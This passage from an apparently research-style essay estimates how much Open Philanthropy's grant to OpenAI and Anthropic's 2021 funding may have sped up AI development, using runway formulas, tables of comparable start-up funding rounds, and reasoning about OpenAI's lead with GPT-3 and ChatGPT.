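A simple formula gives the extra time that the grant could have bought. Added runway equals the grant, multiplied by the share of it that nobody else would have replaced, divided by monthly spending:

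added runway = G × (1 − r) ÷ m

Here G is the grant, r is the share that others would have replaced and m is what the lab spends each month. According to the filing, OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, or $2.39 million a month. Fowler's case against the grant implies a total of about $32 million, because he cited $7.9 million of cloud computing as a quarter of that year's expenses. Spending rose 80 percent in 2018, to $4.30 million a month. The results below are estimates based on the two monthly rates.

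| Share replaced by others | $30 million at the 2017 rate | $30 million at the 2018 rate | One $10 million instalment at the 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 months | 7.0 months | 2.3 months |
| Half | 6.3 months | 3.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 90 percent | 1.3 months | 0.7 months | 0.2 months |

The first column overstates the effect, because Open Philanthropy promised $10 million a year rather than the whole sum at once, and OpenAI's costs were climbing. A replacement share of 90 percent is unlikely given that the fundraising drive fell short by half, but Hoffman's rescue makes zero unlikely too. Around half seems more likely, though this is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to Brockman's email could reasonably choose a higher figure.

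Having more runway also doesn't necessarily speed up a lab's research. A lab that can wait another six months to raise money may raise it that much later and do the same research on the same dates. The grant would have sped OpenAI up only if OpenAI used it to do more each month, or if the extra time let it produce a better result and then raise a larger sum.

OpenAI probably used extra money to expand its work. Its founders had concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power, and Altman testified that OpenAI's success that year at the video game Dota 2 had shown them they needed a great deal more. From 2017 to 2018, its total spending rose by almost $23 million while its wage bill fell slightly. Of its 2018 spending, about $21 million went on salaries, benefits, rent, lawyers and the other expenses itemised in Siviq's copy of the return. The remaining $31 million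 or so probably went mostly on computing. OpenAI could quickly use a donation to run larger experiments, without having to hire people first.

We can estimate the longest delay OpenAI would have faced without Open Philanthropy's money by assuming that its research advanced in proportion to its spending. Open Philanthropy had promised $20 million for the first two years. If nobody had replaced it, OpenAI would have fallen behind by about the time it took to spend $20 million, which is 4.7 months at the 2018 rate. If others had replaced half, the delay would have been 2.3 months. Research has diminishing returns, so the true figures are probably lower.

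The third instalment mattered less because it came in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. That investment would also have let OpenAI buy most of the computing power it had previously gone without. Losing the other $20 million would therefore have caused a lasting delay only if it had postponed Microsoft's investment. It might have, because OpenAI won over Bill Gates only just in time, with an enlarged GPT-2 that it had to pay to train.

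Existing records could settle some of this. The court document listing each donor's gifts by year, together with OpenAI's bank records, would identify who paid the $20 million. OpenAI's budgets for 2017 and 2018 would show which experiments it postponed for lack of money. Letters to Hoffman and Newell might show whether they were prepared to give more than they did. Altman knew where to find rich backers. In June 2015 he proposed Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz for a five-person governing group, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But he also knew all these people in 2018, when he raised only half his target.

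### What investors paid for labs like Anthropic

Tallinn's claim that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic in 2021 concerns a different kind of money and a time when investors were much more generous. It can be checked against what they invested in other AI start-ups with well-known founders before ChatGPT appeared. The sums below are from the companies' announcements, except Inflection's, which became public through a securities filing.

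| Company | Founders | Date | Sum raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI research leaders | May 2021 | $124 million |
| Covariant | Former OpenAI researchers | July 2021 | $80 million, third large round |
| Cohere | A co-inventor of the transformer and colleagues | September 2021 | $40 million |
| Cohere | As above | February 2022 | $125 million, second large round |
| Adept | A former OpenAI vice-president and two co-inventors of the transformer | April 2022 | $65 million |
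| Inflection | A DeepMind co-founder, Hoffman and a DeepMind researcher | 2022 | $225 million |

Tallinn had not named the companies founded by former OpenAI staff that he had in mind, but Covariant and Adept both fit. Both raised tens of millions of dollars from ordinary investors before the ChatGPT boom, which is good evidence that such companies existed. The people who had led the work on GPT-3 could very likely have raised $40 million in 2021.

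Other labs' fundraising is weaker support for the growth claim. In their first large rounds, Cohere raised $40 million and Adept $65 million, or 32 and 52 percent of Anthropic's $124 million Series A. If venture capitalists had offered Anthropic the same amounts, it would have had $59 million to $84 million less to spend on computing power before its next round. Inflection raised much more, but it did so a year after Anthropic's Series A, and one of its founders was a billionaire venture capitalist.

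Anthropic's founders arguably had a better record than any of these teams, so investors might have paid more for them. But Cohere sold access to its models, Covariant sold software for warehouse robots, and Adept planned a product that would operate other software, while Anthropic presented itself as a research company concerned with safety. An investor who liked Cohere's plan to earn money might not have liked a company with no product in view.

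The comparison can't show how Anthropic's own round affected the later ones. An investor considering Adept in April 2022 knew that other people had already put $124 million into a similar company. If Tallinn and Moskovitz helped make such investments look normal, then their investments partly caused the later rounds, which are therefore poor evidence of what would have happened without those investments. The table also leaves out every team that tried and failed to raise money, because nobody announces a failed attempt.

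Khosla's apology for his OpenAI investment shows how recently the market had changed. Covariant's July 2021 round is the only one in the table close to the date of the Series A, and it went to a company that already had customers. The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic could have raised venture funding, but not that it could have afforded the same experiments in the same year. Dated offers from the firms that approached the founders in early 2021 would settle the question if they included amounts and terms.

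### From one lab to the whole field

If the grant sped up OpenAI by a few months, the effect on the pace of AI as a whole would depend on how far ahead OpenAI was and on whether its rivals were following their own timetables or reacting to OpenAI's moves.

Suppose a lab would reach some milestone g months before its nearest rival, and losing a funder would delay the lab by d months. If the rival's date is fixed, the world reaches the milestone later by d or g months, whichever is smaller. If the lab has a 12-month lead and is delayed by 4 months, the milestone is also delayed by 4, because the lab still gets there first. If the lab is delayed by 20 months, the milestone is delayed by only 12, because the rival reaches it first. If the lab was never ahead, losing the funder doesn't delay the milestone.

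If somebody else would have reached a milestone anyway, a grant to the leading lab could have brought it forward by no more than that lab's lead over its nearest rival. The replacement argument is therefore a much better defense against the charge of causing a large speed-up than a small one. A grant that moved the leading lab forward by two months moved the milestone forward by two months, even if a rival was certain to get there the following year.

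Hardly anyone thought OpenAI led the field when it received the grant. In February 2018 Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". He called this exactly right and added that no other path could hope to "hold a candle to Google". Khosla also saw Google as formidable. He told Fortune that he backed OpenAI partly because he wanted a second Western effort to compete with China's Baidu, which was recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters. Google researchers had invented the transformer in 2017. Given what people knew then, slowing OpenAI by a few months seemed unlikely to slow the field.

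But OpenAI reached the milestone first. It published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in May 2020. South Korea's Naver announced a model of similar size a year later, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs followed in August 2021, and DeepMind published a larger one that December. OpenAI's lead of about 12 months was longer than any delay that losing the grant could plausibly have caused. So if the grant brought OpenAI's language models forward at all, it probably brought forward the first very large model from any lab by the same amount.

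The lead may understate OpenAI's effect, because all three rivals had seen GPT-3 before they announced their models. By Hao's account, Google and Meta were reluctant to pay for such models even after seeing it. If a rival starts only when it sees the leader's result, delaying the leader also delays the rival, so the damage could be greater than the lead suggests.

ChatGPT's release suggests a slightly different conclusion. OpenAI probably did not bring the underlying capability forward by many years, but it quite likely started the commercial race sooner than Google would have. Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it to the public as a general chatbot. It announced Bard, based on LaMDA, in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. That is too little time to build a large language model from nothing, so Google already had the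 technology, and OpenAI made it more willing to release it. Anthropic had also built a chatbot and was holding it back.

OpenAI also felt pressure from its competitors. In a message in the court record, someone at OpenAI objected to rushing something out within weeks "at any cost" because of a rumour that Stability AI was about to release a similar model openly. OpenAI's leaders also argued about Hoffman, who had kept OpenAI alive in 2017 and later co-founded Inflection to compete with it, which left Sutskever feeling betrayed. By October 2022 they were considering a rule that would stop their investors from backing competing labs. People who had funded or worked at one lab were by then helping to create others, which makes it even harder to say how the field would have looked if the first lab had been slower.

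Anthropic, by contrast, was behind OpenAI in 2021. Had its Series A been smaller, some other lab would still have reached the next milestone first, so by the rule above the direct delay to the field would have been zero. Any acceleration Anthropic caused came from the competition it created later. That effect could be large, but its size depends mostly on what Anthropic did with Google's and Amazon's billions. The Series A contributed to it only if raising half as much would have kept Anthropic from becoming a serious competitor.

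Delaying GPT-3 might not have delayed advanced AI by as much, since latecomers can catch up. Extending the estimates for the OpenAI grant to advanced AI requires one more number, the share of the GPT-3 delay that would have lasted until advanced AI arrived.

| Share replaced by others | Delay to OpenAI | Share that lasts | Delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 months | All | 4.7 months |
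| Half | 2.3 months | 10 percent | About a week |
| 90 percent | 2 weeks | 1 percent | About 3 hours |

There is no evidence in the record on whether the share that lasts is nearer to 1 percent or to 100, so the middle row is not a best guess. This share is the least certain number in the calculation and the one that affects the answer most. NickLaing's instinct was that a somewhat safer OpenAI was not worth making the race 0.1 percent faster. If advanced AI was ten years away, the grant would fail that test in the first two rows and pass it in the third.

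Google's internal budgets would narrow the range of estimates more than any evidence from OpenAI. If Google's managers had approved a GPT-3-sized training run before May 2020, or had set a date for releasing LaMDA before November 2022, then the field was advancing independently of OpenAI and would mostly have made up for a delay of a few months there. If they approved the spending only after seeing what OpenAI had done, much more of the delay would have lasted.
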